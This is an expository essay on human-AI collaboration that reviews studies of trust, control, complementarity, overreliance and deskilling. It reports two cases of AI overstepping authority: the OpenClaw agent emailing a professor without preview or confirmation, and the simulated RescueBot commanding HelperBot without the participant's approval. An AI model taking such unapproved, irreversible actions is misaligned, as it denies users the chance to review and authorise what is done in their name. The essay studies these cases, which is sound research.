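The three tasks with flawed plans were also the ones that people in an earlier trial had considered riskiest, and the tasks differed in other ways too, so the experiment can't separate the effect of an unreliable plan from that of a risky task. It gives better evidence that people can have real control, use it, and still misjudge the agent.

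### An email the agent sent without asking

The value of a check depends on when it happens. The analyst's reading saves money because she does it before the notices go out. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) observed how people react when an agent leaves no time for such a check. Twenty computer science students used OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer and can read and write files, run commands and send messages. The students gave it five tasks and rated each task from 1 to 5.

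| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan two days of work | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The students trusted the agent least with the email, and their demand for approval was by far the strongest there. All 20 mentioned that the agent had sent it without showing a preview or asking for confirmation. One acknowledged telling the agent to send it but still thought it should have stopped for a review. The researchers call this *delegation regret*, meaning regret that the agent acted beyond what the person would have authorised, even if it did the job well.

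The assignment check had higher stakes, since a mistake could mean submitting the wrong file, but students were content to let the agent proceed. They could check the file before submitting it, but nobody could take back the email once it was sent. Pochampally and colleagues argue that people withdraw trust when an action is irreversible and visible to others, not simply when the stakes are high. They add that the two tasks differed in several ways, so they can't tell which difference mattered.

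Students also rated the email as the least successful task, by at least 0.6 points, so some of the drop in trust may be a reaction to the worse result rather than to the missing approval step. The demand for approval is harder to explain this way because the gap is so large.

The study is often relevant to design, but it doesn't show that control raises trust, because every student used the same agent with the same permissions. A student who got a preview might use the agent more while trusting it as little as before. That would be sensible, because the preview would let her stop a bad email but wouldn't make the agent a better writer. Testing the effect of a preview would require a second group that had one.

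Who starts the delegation may matter too. Pochampally and colleagues cite research by Adam and colleagues in which people felt more in control and were more satisfied when they started it themselves, while delegation started by the system could provoke resistance. Pochampally and colleagues also suggest setting permissions by type of action, such as always asking before sending an email but never before searching files. In the bus project, this would let the analyst focus on actions that can't be usefully corrected later, without having to give the constant commands that overwhelmed people who micromanaged an AI aircraft.

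### Giving authority back

If an agent oversteps its authority, returning some control to the person might help restore trust. In the Delft University of Technology master's thesis *Put Words into Action*, Kroon (2025) tested this with 30 people in a simulated search and rescue mission. Each participant led two robots. RescueBot explored by itself but had to ask the participant before getting help from HelperBot, which followed orders.

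After about four minutes, RescueBot ordered HelperBot to assist it without asking first. It then promised to do better. For half of the participants, RescueBot also began to recommend actions instead of announcing them, and a new button on the screen let them block it from calling on HelperBot at all. Participants rated their trust three times.

| | Before the violation | After the violation | At the end |
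|---|---|---|---|
| Promise only | 66.3 | 60.2 | 58.8 |
| Promise and returned authority | 63.8 | 61.7 | 55.1 |

Trust kept falling in both groups, by a further 1.4 points on average with the promise alone and 5.9 points with the returned authority. The difference wasn't statistically significant. With only 15 people in each group, the results are compatible with returned authority having lowered trust by about 13 points compared with the promise alone, raised it by about 4, or anything in between. They don't support the idea that returning control repairs trust, but they can't rule out a small benefit.

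Kroon suggests that the button may have reminded people of the violation. Of the 15 people who had the button, nine pressed it at least once, so most did want to use their new authority. The general decline in trust may also have been partly due to slow software. As the mission went on, the simulation slowed from about a tenth of a second per step to over a second, and several participants complained that the robots were slow.

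The violation was also rather mild. RescueBot broke the rules to clear an obstacle or rescue someone, which served the mission, and at least one participant wrote afterwards that the robots had followed every decision. If some people didn't notice that they had lost authority, getting it back would be unlikely to affect their trust much. Kroon also cites earlier research on teams of three in which giving a robot more authority increased people's trust in it and willingness to work with it. That counts against any simple rule that people trust machines more when they have more control over them.

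### Real control, felt control and reliability

The studies are easier to compare when grouped by the kind of control people had and by whether the AI's reliability varied. Without these distinctions, their findings on whether control raises trust look contradictory.

| Study | Control | Real or felt | AI's reliability varied? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McDonald and Gonzalez | Setting two of the partner's habits | Real | No | Higher ratings and more use; trust not measured |
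| Hastie and colleagues | Choosing the robots' actions or agreeing to them | Real, in two degrees | No | No overall difference in trust |
| He, Demartini and Gadiraju | Editing plans, correcting actions | Real | Partly, between different tasks | No significant effect on trust ratings; no better calibration |
| Kroon | Restricting what one robot may ask of another | Real | No | No significant effect on trust repair |
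| Gong and Gong | Whatever each person's own tools allowed | Felt | No | Weak correlation with trust; route through reliability not supported |
| Pochampally and colleagues | The same for everyone | Neither varied | No | Least trust where the agent sent an email unasked |

The clearest benefit of control is that people rate an AI partner more highly and are more likely to choose it. Three experiments that varied real control and measured trust found no reliable increase in trust, though two of them were very small. This may be because people treat control as a safeguard and not as a sign of a better AI. It may also be because the trust questionnaires were too crude to detect a change, or because participants didn't feel the control they had.

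None of the experiments varied people's actual control separately from their feeling of control. A working button usually gives people both, so they might use the AI more because they are better protected against errors or because feeling in control is pleasant. The difference matters to the office because better protection is worth paying for, while the feeling alone could lead the analyst's colleague to delegate work that she should do herself.

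### An experiment that would separate them

An experiment to settle the matter would vary three things independently, with participants correcting an agent's work under eight combinations of conditions:

- The agent is right 90% or 60% of the time, on the same tasks.
- The participant's corrections either change the final result or have no effect on it.
- The screen either confirms each correction at once or shows no response.

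Some participants would therefore feel in control when they were not, and others would be in control without feeling that they were. Because the study would mislead some participants, the researchers would have to use harmless tasks and explain the deception afterwards.

People who check an agent's work see more of its mistakes, which could lower their trust for a reason unrelated to control. To prevent this, the researchers would reveal the correct answers to the same sample of tasks in every group. They would then ask participants how many of the next 100 tasks the agent would get right alone, how many the team would get right, and how many they wanted to delegate. Asking about the agent and the team separately would show whether a good safeguard leads people to overrate the agent itself.

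The costs from the depot notices show how a well-informed participant should behave. Suppose that she catches 70% of errors at $1 per check and that doing a task by hand costs $6. Her expected loss from delegating a task is then:

| | Agent right 90% of the time | Agent right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections take effect | $4 | $13 |
| Corrections have no effect | $11 | $41 |

She should delegate only in the top left case, whatever the screen shows. Her estimate of the agent's own accuracy should depend only on how often it is right. If the confirmations on the screen raise that estimate, felt control is distorting her trust. If they make her delegate more without changing the estimate, felt control affects only her reliance. The most worrying result would be if people who feel in control kept delegating when the agent's accuracy dropped to 60%.

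If trust scores varied as much as in Kroon's experiment, where the standard deviation was about 14 points, researchers would need about 250 people for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point effect of felt control. For the same chance of detecting whether the effect is five points larger with an unreliable agent than with a reliable one, they would need about 1,000 people, more than the 751 in the table's six studies combined. Testing each person under several conditions would reduce the number needed, but people who had used a working button would soon notice one that did nothing.

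## Whether the team does better than its stronger member

Giving the analyst control over the agent can reduce errors that reach the depots, but the office also wants to know whether the two work better together than either would alone. *Augmentation* means that the team does better than the person alone. Complementarity, which researchers often call *synergy*, is a stricter standard because it requires the team to do better than its stronger member.

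In the earlier example of 100 complaints, the team got 78 right. It passed the first test but not the second, because the agent alone got 80 right.

The right yardstick depends on whether the office can leave the decision to the agent. If a person has to make it for legal or ethical reasons, augmentation is the right test. If the office could leave the complaints to the agent, a team that scores 78 takes up the analyst's time and gets more complaints wrong than the agent would alone.

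### The 2024 meta-analysis

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) looked for experiments that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. They found 74 qualifying papers out of 5,126, published between January 2020 and June 2023. These 74 papers contained 106 experiments and 370 effects.

They measured each effect with Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the scores' standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

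| Comparisons | Effects | Team against person alone | Team against the better member |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | +0.64 | −0.23 |
| Person stronger alone | 121 | +0.40 | +0.46 |
| AI stronger alone | 249 | +0.74 | −0.54 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | +0.65 | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | +0.52 | +0.19 (not significant) |

On average, AI helped people a lot, but using the stronger member alone would have worked better still. The 95% interval for that loss runs from −0.39 to −0.07. (When the person is stronger, the two yardsticks are the same comparison, so the two figures in that row ought to match. They differ because they come from separate statistical models. In models fitted to those 121 effects alone, both are 0.39.)

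Results vary widely around the average. In 140 of 315 comparisons of accuracy in decision tasks (44%), the team was more accurate than either member alone, so complementarity is fairly common.

The best predictor of whether a team did better than its stronger member was whether the human or the AI was stronger. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, who used the same design and AI accuracy for different tasks.

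| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, the person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI on it, but they didn't measure this judgement.

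Teams did significantly better on creation tasks, which have open-ended answers, than on decision tasks, where people choose an option or give a number. I suspect the stronger-member effect explains much of this difference. In creation tasks, teams beat the AI alone by 1.07 but the person alone by only 0.52, so the person was probably the stronger member in most of them. If so, the advantage on creation tasks may shrink as AI gets better at writing and drawing.

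Explanations and confidence scores, which researchers have studied heavily, made no significant difference. Only three experiments tested a fixed division of labour, assigning separate subtasks to the person and the AI beforehand. Their average effect was +0.22, which wasn't significant. In one, physical therapists corrected the features that an AI used to assess patients. Together they were 93% accurate, compared with 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. In another, people edited summaries that an AI had written, and the edited summaries were slightly worse than those people wrote by themselves.

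Comparing teams with their better member slightly understates how well they do, because luck has often inflated the higher of two measured scores. The age of the experiments is a more serious problem, since the newest date from mid-2023 and many used simple statistical models. Teams' average performance relative to their better member rose from −0.56 in experiments published in 2020 to +0.11 in those published in 2023, which might suggest that better AI was making it easier for teams to outperform their better member.

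### Newer studies with generative AI

More recent evidence doesn't support that hope. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI on an almost entirely different set of studies. Their October 2026 results cover 1,955 effects from 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53, but teams fell short of their better member by 0.35 (95% interval −0.52 to −0.18). The shortfall shrinks to 0.20 without the eight experiments that the researchers flagged as outliers. The intervals for 2024 and 2026 overlap, so teams haven't clearly become worse at beating their better member either.

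The second comparison rests on much less evidence than the first. Only 54 experiments measured the AI alone, while 451 allowed a comparison of the team with the person. An office therefore can't tell from most of this literature whether it needed the person.

Dividing the work between the person and the AI was associated with better results on both measures, but Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test, because the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. AI agents did nearly all the searching, reading and data extraction for the analysis, and the checks on their work were small for an analysis of this size. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves. A second AI agreed with 83% of the decisions about which papers to include, and found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in 30 papers.

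The difference between the standards of comparison is clear in medicine. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases.

 

Physicians with a language model scored 76% and those without one scored 74%, a difference that wasn't significant. In the same study, the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

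Later designs have narrowed the gap. In the randomised trial *From Tool to Teammate*, 70 clinicians worked with a system that compared their diagnosis with its own and commented on the differences. They were 85% accurate when the AI gave its opinion first, 82% when they gave theirs first, and 75% with the usual resources. The AI alone scored 90%, which wasn't significantly different from either team's score. A smaller study, *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, had a similar result on five cases: physicians scored 29.0 alone and 33.6 with AI, while the AI alone scored 33.8. Clinicians did better with the AI's help in both studies, but neither study showed that the team did better than the AI alone.

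### Combining two estimates of one quantity

A calculation shows why a weaker member only sometimes helps. Suppose the bus office wants to know how much ridership fell, in percent, on a strike day. Each depot's records give an independent estimate with an error variance of 4, so a typical error is two percentage points. The agent averages the estimates from four depots, which reduces its error variance to 1. The analyst has one depot's estimate, with an error variance of 4.

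If hers is a fifth depot, the best estimate is the average of all five, which gives the agent's figure a weight of 0.8 and hers 0.2. The joint variance is 4/5, or 0.8. The team's estimate is better than the agent's, even though the analyst's own estimate is much worse.

Now suppose that her depot is one of the agent's four. Her estimate contains nothing new, so the best weight on the agent is 1. If she still uses 0.8, she counts her depot twice. It gets a weight of 0.4 and the other three get 0.2 each, so the joint variance is

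4 × (0.4² + 3 × 0.2²) = 1.12,

which is worse than the agent alone.

In general, let *σ*ₕ and *σ*ₐ be the standard deviations of the person's and the AI's errors, and *ρ* the correlation between those errors. If neither estimate is biased and the AI's gets a weight of *w*, the joint variance is

*w*²*σ*ₐ² + (1 − *w*)²*σ*ₕ² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*ρσ*ₕ*σ*ₐ,

and the weight that makes it smallest is

*w* = (*σ*ₕ² − *ρσ*ₕ*σ*ₐ) / (*σ*ₕ² + *σ*ₐ² − 2*ρσ*ₕ*σ*ₐ).

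| Analyst's depot | Correlation of errors | Weight on the agent | Joint variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth one | 0 | 0.8 (best) | 0.8 |
| One of the agent's four | 0.5 | 1 (best) | 1 |
| One of the agent's four | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.12 |

The person adds nothing when the correlation *ρ* equals *σ*ₐ/*σ*ₕ, which is 0.5 here. At higher correlations, the best weight on the AI is above 1. At 0.8 it is 1.33, so the office would have to subtract a third of the analyst's estimate, which hardly anyone would think to do.

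A formula, instead of a person, can combine human and AI judgments. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* statistically pooled physicians' diagnoses with those of language models, and the mixed groups were more accurate than physicians or models alone. The physicians evidently had something to add, which makes it more likely that teams in other medical studies lost accuracy because of how they combined the two opinions.

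### Why a stronger AI is harder to improve on

The same arithmetic could also explain the pattern in the 2024 meta-analysis. Suppose people always give the AI's estimate a weight of 0.3, whether or not the AI is more accurate, and their errors are independent of the AI's.

| | Person's variance | AI's variance | Team's variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person stronger | 1 | 4 | 0.85 |
| AI stronger | 4 | 1 | 2.05 |

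The team does better than either member alone when the AI is the weaker one. With a stronger AI, the person improves a lot, but the team does much worse than the AI alone. Keeping the same habit would be enough to cause this, even if people were no worse at judging when to trust the stronger AI.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people gave AI predictions too little weight, more because they overrated their own information than because they underrated the AI. In their analysis, the best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the rest, along with the AI's predictions. Once the confident cases were automated, however, showing people the predictions added almost nothing.

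The range of weights that let the team beat the AI also narrows as the AI improves. With independent errors and an AI variance of 1, the team does better if the analyst gives the AI's estimate a weight between 0.6 and 1. If the AI's variance falls to 0.25, the weight has to be between 0.88 and 1. Even the best weight then gives a variance only 6% lower than the AI's alone, compared with 20% before, and the analyst stops adding anything once the correlation between their errors reaches 0.25.

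AI was already the stronger member in two thirds of the effects in the 2024 meta-analysis. If it becomes stronger in more tasks and people keep using it the same way, we should expect larger gains over the person alone and fewer teams that beat the AI. I wouldn't use −0.54 as a forecast, because it comes from older systems and mostly from tasks where the person and the AI each made the whole decision. The analyst would do best to find information the agent doesn't have, such as a fifth depot's records, instead of forming a second opinion from the same data.

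People might also learn to weigh their own judgment against the AI's more accurately. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis. In studies that told participants the correct outcomes, teams did somewhat better relative to their stronger member, though the evidence was tentative. Explanations were associated with teams outperforming their stronger member when participants also got this feedback, and with teams doing worse than that member when they didn't.

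### The MIT study of overlapping evidence

On 30 November 2026, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) press release publicised research on people who don't notice when an AI repeats what they already know. According to WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, even the most capable assistant won't make such people more accurate. The paper, *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), makes a narrower claim.

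Its model applies the logic of the depots to yes-or-no questions:

1. Each question has a pool of clues. The person has some of them and the AI has some. The *overlap*, *λ*, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has.
2. Each party turns its clues into a score, which is positive if they favour "yes" and negative if they favour "no". A larger score means stronger evidence.
3. The person multiplies the AI's score by her *trust*, *β*, adds it to her own score and answers according to the sign of the total.

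This describes someone who ignores the overlap completely, which researchers call *correlation neglect*. In the full model, people can also notice part of the overlap and adjust for it. Someone who allowed for all of it and set *β* to 1 would never do worse than either member, so any loss must come from how the person uses the advice. In an earlier theoretical paper, *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) described this as a balance between the value of what the AI adds and the loss from using it badly.

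With complete neglect, the AI can make the person less accurate only if

*λ* > 1 − *β*/2.

When *β* is 1, this means she already has more than half of the AI's clues. Suppose she has 90% of them. An AI with less than 80% of her capability (how informative all her clues are together) makes her do worse. Between 80% and about 107%, the team does better than either member alone. Above that, the AI alone does better than the team.

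Lower trust partly protects her from double-counting, so accuracy isn't always highest when trust is 1. But with lower trust, the AI alone also overtakes the team sooner.

Kong and colleagues emphasise that a more capable AI can make the team less accurate. In their model, this happens only while the AI is weak, and the effect is small. Their accuracy formula implies that when *β* is 1, double-counting lowers the person's accuracy by at most about 1.4 percentage points compared with working alone. The loss is larger if she trusts the AI too much.

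The press release makes two claims that go further than the model. First, in the model, a capable enough AI does improve on the person alone even if she ignores the overlap, unless the overlap is complete. Second, according to the release, a team with high neglect and high overlap will do worse than either member alone. In the model, the team can do worse than its stronger member but never worse than both, because adding two scores with positive weights can't give a less reliable answer than the weaker score.

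### What the MIT data show

Kong and colleagues used existing data from ChatBench, a 2025 study in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Workers first gave their own answer and said how confident they were. They then saw a response from either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, and answered again. The analysis covers 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers.

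Accuracy rose from 61.2% alone to 82.4% with AI, a large gain on the first yardstick. On the second, the two models differed.

| | Team | AI alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 88.4% | Significant |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 79.5% | 78.7% | Not significant |

The workers mainly erred by giving the AI too little weight. The estimate of *β* was 0.285, so they used its evidence at about a quarter of the ideal strength. At that level of trust, a person who ignored the overlap entirely would be harmed only if it exceeded 86%. The estimated overlap was 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, and about 20% in mathematics, where it was highest. The data also ruled out the possibility that the workers ignored the overlap completely, but couldn't be used to determine how much of it they noticed. The warning about double-counting therefore comes from the model, and these workers were far from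 the conditions in which it would apply.

To estimate how better trust would affect accuracy, the researchers simulated a rule that chose between the worker's answer and the AI's whenever they disagreed. With GPT-4o, the rule followed the AI in 92% of disagreements, while real workers did so in 70%. The rule raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%, still slightly below that of the AI alone. With Llama, the rule lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, apparently because workers could read the model's answer and catch errors that the rule couldn't detect.

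The low value of *β* may exaggerate how much people distrusted the AI. The researchers measured the strength of the AI's evidence by how often it got each question right over as many as 50 attempts. Workers saw only one response, so they couldn't tell which questions it usually got right, and this may partly explain why they gave its answers too little weight.

Double-counting may matter more when people and AI study the same evidence, such as an X-ray. An interview published by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes an experiment in which an AI was more accurate than most radiologists but didn't improve their average accuracy. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI's predictions were confident and less accurate when they were uncertain. The researchers found that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight and also didn't account for the overlap between its information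 and their own.

### The US Air Force's planning trial

Military planning is a harder test because a plan has many parts and people can improve on a draft. In 2025, the US Air Force ran a trial called DASH 3, in which seven development teams worked with American, Canadian and British operators on tools that propose battle plans. The plans covered matters such as a bomber's route and supporting aircraft.

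The only figures here come from the service's own account, published by DVIDS, the US military's media outlet. The machines produced plans in under a minute, and 97% of the best machine's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard.

This compares the best machines with typical people, which favours the machines. The account omits the number of plans, who judged them, and whether the judges knew which were machine-made. The simulation left out most weather effects, which the organisers added by hand.

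Even if the figures are right, they don't show how well people and machines plan together, because the account gives no score for joint plans. One operator said some of the AI's output was "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. She was describing her own experience of augmentation, but nobody reports whether her finished plans were better than the AI's drafts.

Improving on a machine this good would be difficult if people could only accept its plan or substitute their own. Out of 100 machine plans, three would fail. If an operator spotted all three and 48% of her replacements were viable, she would add about 1.4 viable plans. If she also replaced three good plans by mistake, she would lose about 1.6. She might do much better by repairing the machine's plan or choosing another of its plans, so a useful trial would let operators do either and compare the results with the machine's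 original plans and the operators' own.

The comparison should also weigh failures by their consequences. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a person may be worth including despite a lower average score if she prevents rare but very serious errors. For example, an operator who rejects four good plans and stops one that would have lost an aircraft is worth having, even though she lowers the share of viable plans.

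## How AI advice changes people's own judgement

Having an operator to stop the one plan that would lose an aircraft is worthwhile only if she still checks plans closely after weeks of seeing good ones. AI advice may make her put in less effort or become overconfident, and over time she may lose the skill to spot a bad plan.

Most research on these effects compares people who have an AI with people who don't, so it can't show whether a better AI makes the effects stronger. That requires experiments that vary how good the AI is.

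### Recruiters with a stronger and a weaker AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to each judge 44 applications for a software job. They had to choose whom to interview based only on the applicants' mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so he could score every decision as right or wrong.

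Some recruiters, chosen at random, worked without AI. Others had a weaker AI that was right about 75% of the time, a stronger one that was right about 85% of the time, or a "perfect" one that reported the correct answer. The instructions described how accurate each AI was. After 12 practice applications with feedback, the recruiters judged the 32 that counted, with a bonus for accuracy. The table's figure for each AI is the average without AI plus that AI's estimated effect.

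| | No AI | Weaker AI | Stronger AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy weighted by confidence (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| Followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |

Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters with the stronger AI were less accurate than those with the weaker one. But the difference in correct decisions is one percentage point and could easily be due to chance (*p* is about 0.5). The gap in the confidence-weighted score is borderline significant (*p* is 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis). There is much stronger evidence that recruiters with the weaker AI spent longer on each application, by about 11 seconds, but they didn't open significantly more of its sections.

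Recruiters with the stronger AI spent about as long on each application as those with no AI, which doesn't fit the title's suggestion that good AI puts people to sleep. The weaker AI seems instead to have slowed people down, perhaps because they had to reconcile its recommendations with their own impressions.

The figures for how often recruiters followed the AI are also odd. If following means making the decision the AI recommended, the figures imply that recruiters with the weaker AI rejected about 95% of its wrong recommendations, which is hard to believe when recruiters were right 72% of the time on their own.

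Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes a popular account of the experiment from Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, in which recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with no AI. On average, those with high-quality AI made better decisions, although that difference isn't significant either. Collins doubts that the accuracy result would replicate. He also points out that the instructions differed in more than the percentages. Recruiters were told that the stronger AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some". The wording alone might have changed how carefully people worked.

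His main objection is that the stronger AI would have scored 85% on its own, while the recruiters using it scored 74%, so on this task they would have done better to rely less on their own judgement. Even recruiters who had read that their AI was right more than 99% of the time overruled it in about 15% of cases.

### When it makes sense to check less

Putting in less effort isn't always a mistake. In the earlier example of notices to the depots, a wrong notice costs $100 (*L*), a check costs $1 (*k*) and the analyst catches 70% of the errors (*c*). If the agent errs in a share *p* of notices, checking is worthwhile when

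*pcL* > *k*.

With these numbers, she should check as long as the agent gets more than about 1.4% of its notices wrong.

| Agent's error rate | Worth checking? | Errors reaching the depots, per 1,000 notices | Expected cost per notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Yes | 30 | $4.00 |
| 2% | Yes | 6 | $1.60 |
| 1% | No | 10 | $1.00 |

When the office replaces the agent that errs 2% of the time with one that errs 1%, more errors reach the depots. The office is still better off, because it saves more on checking than it loses to the extra errors.

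Dell'Acqua proves a more general version of this. In his model, a person receives a signal from the AI and can then spend a fixed amount of effort to find the right answer for certain. She does so only when the signal leaves her in enough doubt. A more precise AI leaves her in doubt less often, so she checks less, and her decisions can become less accurate. She is never worse off by her own measure, which counts both accuracy and effort, because she could always treat the more precise signal as if it were the less precise one.

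Problems arise when the person who bears the cost of checking doesn't bear the full cost of an error. Suppose a wrong notice costs the office $100 but causes the analyst only $30 worth of trouble. She will stop checking once the agent's error rate falls below about 4.8%. At a 4% error rate, the office then loses $4 per notice instead of the $2.20 it would lose if she checked. A less accurate agent would get her checking again, but rewarding her for catching errors would be cheaper.

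She also has to track the agent's error rate. Reading a random one in 20 notices would cost an average of five cents per notice and would eventually show her whether the rate had changed.

When an error is very expensive, even a good agent may not be worth using. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) argues, in terms of transaction costs, that close monitoring can make a human the cheaper choice for tasks with serious consequences. If a wrong notice cost $5,000, an agent with a 1% error rate would cost the office $16 per notice even with the analyst's checks. Writing each notice by hand would cost $6, assuming no errors.

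### Giving up "I don't know"

Sometimes the right judgement is to admit that one doesn't know the answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people to test whether AI makes them less likely to do so. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that the AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong.

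In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult the AI declined only 6%. Later experiments also scored the answers. When no money was at stake, people were right 27.5% of the time without AI and 9.2% with it. One experiment also asked people to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. When no money was at stake, the average rating was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it.

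Some groups earned ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. The third study, which reminded people of these stakes before every question, gave the following results. The share of wrong answers is what remains after subtracting right answers and declined questions.

| | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no stakes | 32% | 28% | 40% |
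| AI, no stakes | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, stakes | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI, stakes | 8% | 16% | 76% |

At these rates, a person playing for money would lose about 3 cents over six questions without AI and about 36 cents with it. Playing for money made people consult the AI less and answer more accurately, but people with AI still declined to answer far less often than people without it. The effect was just as large in another experiment, where the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it.

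The researchers made sure nearly all the advice was bad so they could see how people respond to bad advice, so these results don't measure what AI does in ordinary use. When they tried three leading models on the same questions, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right on the others. If everyone had copied the AI, and a wrong answer lost as much as a right one earned, an AI that was right on more than about 44% of these questions would have improved on the result without AI or stakes.

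Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the AI was too unreliable for sensible delegation to explain the effect, but the participants didn't know how unreliable it was. Without stakes, a wrong answer had no penalty, so they had no reason to ignore a suggestion. With stakes, answering was worthwhile if the chance of being right was above one half, and someone used to good chatbots could reasonably have expected better odds than that. The experiments do show that people failed to notice how bad the advice was, and some must have given up answers they would have got right alone.

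The paper is a preprint and hasn't yet been peer reviewed. It also doesn't show whether people would decline as rarely with an AI that is usually right, or how the effect changes as AI improves.

### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, define *cognitive surrender* as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, so that it overrides the person's own intuition and reasoning. They contrast it with *cognitive offloading*, in which someone hands over a particular task, such as a sum, but keeps thinking about the problem.

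They tested the idea with puzzles that tempt people into a wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10. Participants could consult a chatbot on each puzzle, and hidden instructions made it give the right answer about half the time and the tempting wrong answer otherwise.

In the first study, 359 people worked on seven puzzles.

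| | Correct |
|---|---|
| Without AI | 45.8% |
| With AI, when its answer was right | 71.0% |
| With AI, when its answer was wrong | 31.5% |

People consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

Participants' accuracy with AI, averaged across the chatbot's right and wrong answers, was still about 51%, some five points higher than without it. Even a chatbot that was wrong half the time seems to have helped these participants slightly more than it harmed them. The 80% figure exaggerates how much they surrendered their own judgement, because the chatbot's wrong answers were ones that people often give by themselves. Some participants who "followed" it would have made the same mistake anyway.

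The effect on confidence is more worrying. Participants' confidence in their answers averaged 65% without AI and 77% with it, but their accuracy was only 5 points higher with AI. Those who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot weren't significantly less confident. In a later study that asked about confidence on each puzzle separately, people were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right.

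This study comes closer to testing AI quality, because the researchers varied whether each answer was correct, but everyone used the same unreliable chatbot. A better test would give some people a chatbot that is right 60% of the time and others one that is right 95% of the time, and let each group learn how reliable its chatbot is.

The word "surrender" suggests that people have given up something they should have kept, but Shaw and Nave say that surrender is "not inherently irrational" and that deferring to a better system may be the best choice. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term for cases where the AI's output replaces a person's judgement. It warns that describing AI systems as if they "know" or "understand" may encourage this. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) uses the more neutral "cognitive deference" and asks whether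 people defer only as far as the system's demonstrated abilities justify.

The neutral term fits the evidence better because the experiments recorded people's answers and couldn't directly measure how much they had thought about them. Someone who reads the chatbot's reasoning and is wrongly convinced by it has made a mistake, but hasn't necessarily stopped thinking.

### Whether people lose skill

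Effort and confidence can change from one task to the next, but a loss of skill would persist when the AI is switched off. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can highlight possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that introduced such a system. They compared how often doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, before and after its introduction.

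In the three months before they began using AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI. The drop was six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

The comparison is observational, however, and didn't include similar centres that went without AI over the same months. Other changes between the two periods, such as in patients, staff or workload, could have contributed. The centres carried out many more colonoscopies in the second period, counting those with AI, and busier doctors may miss more. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but other differences could remain.

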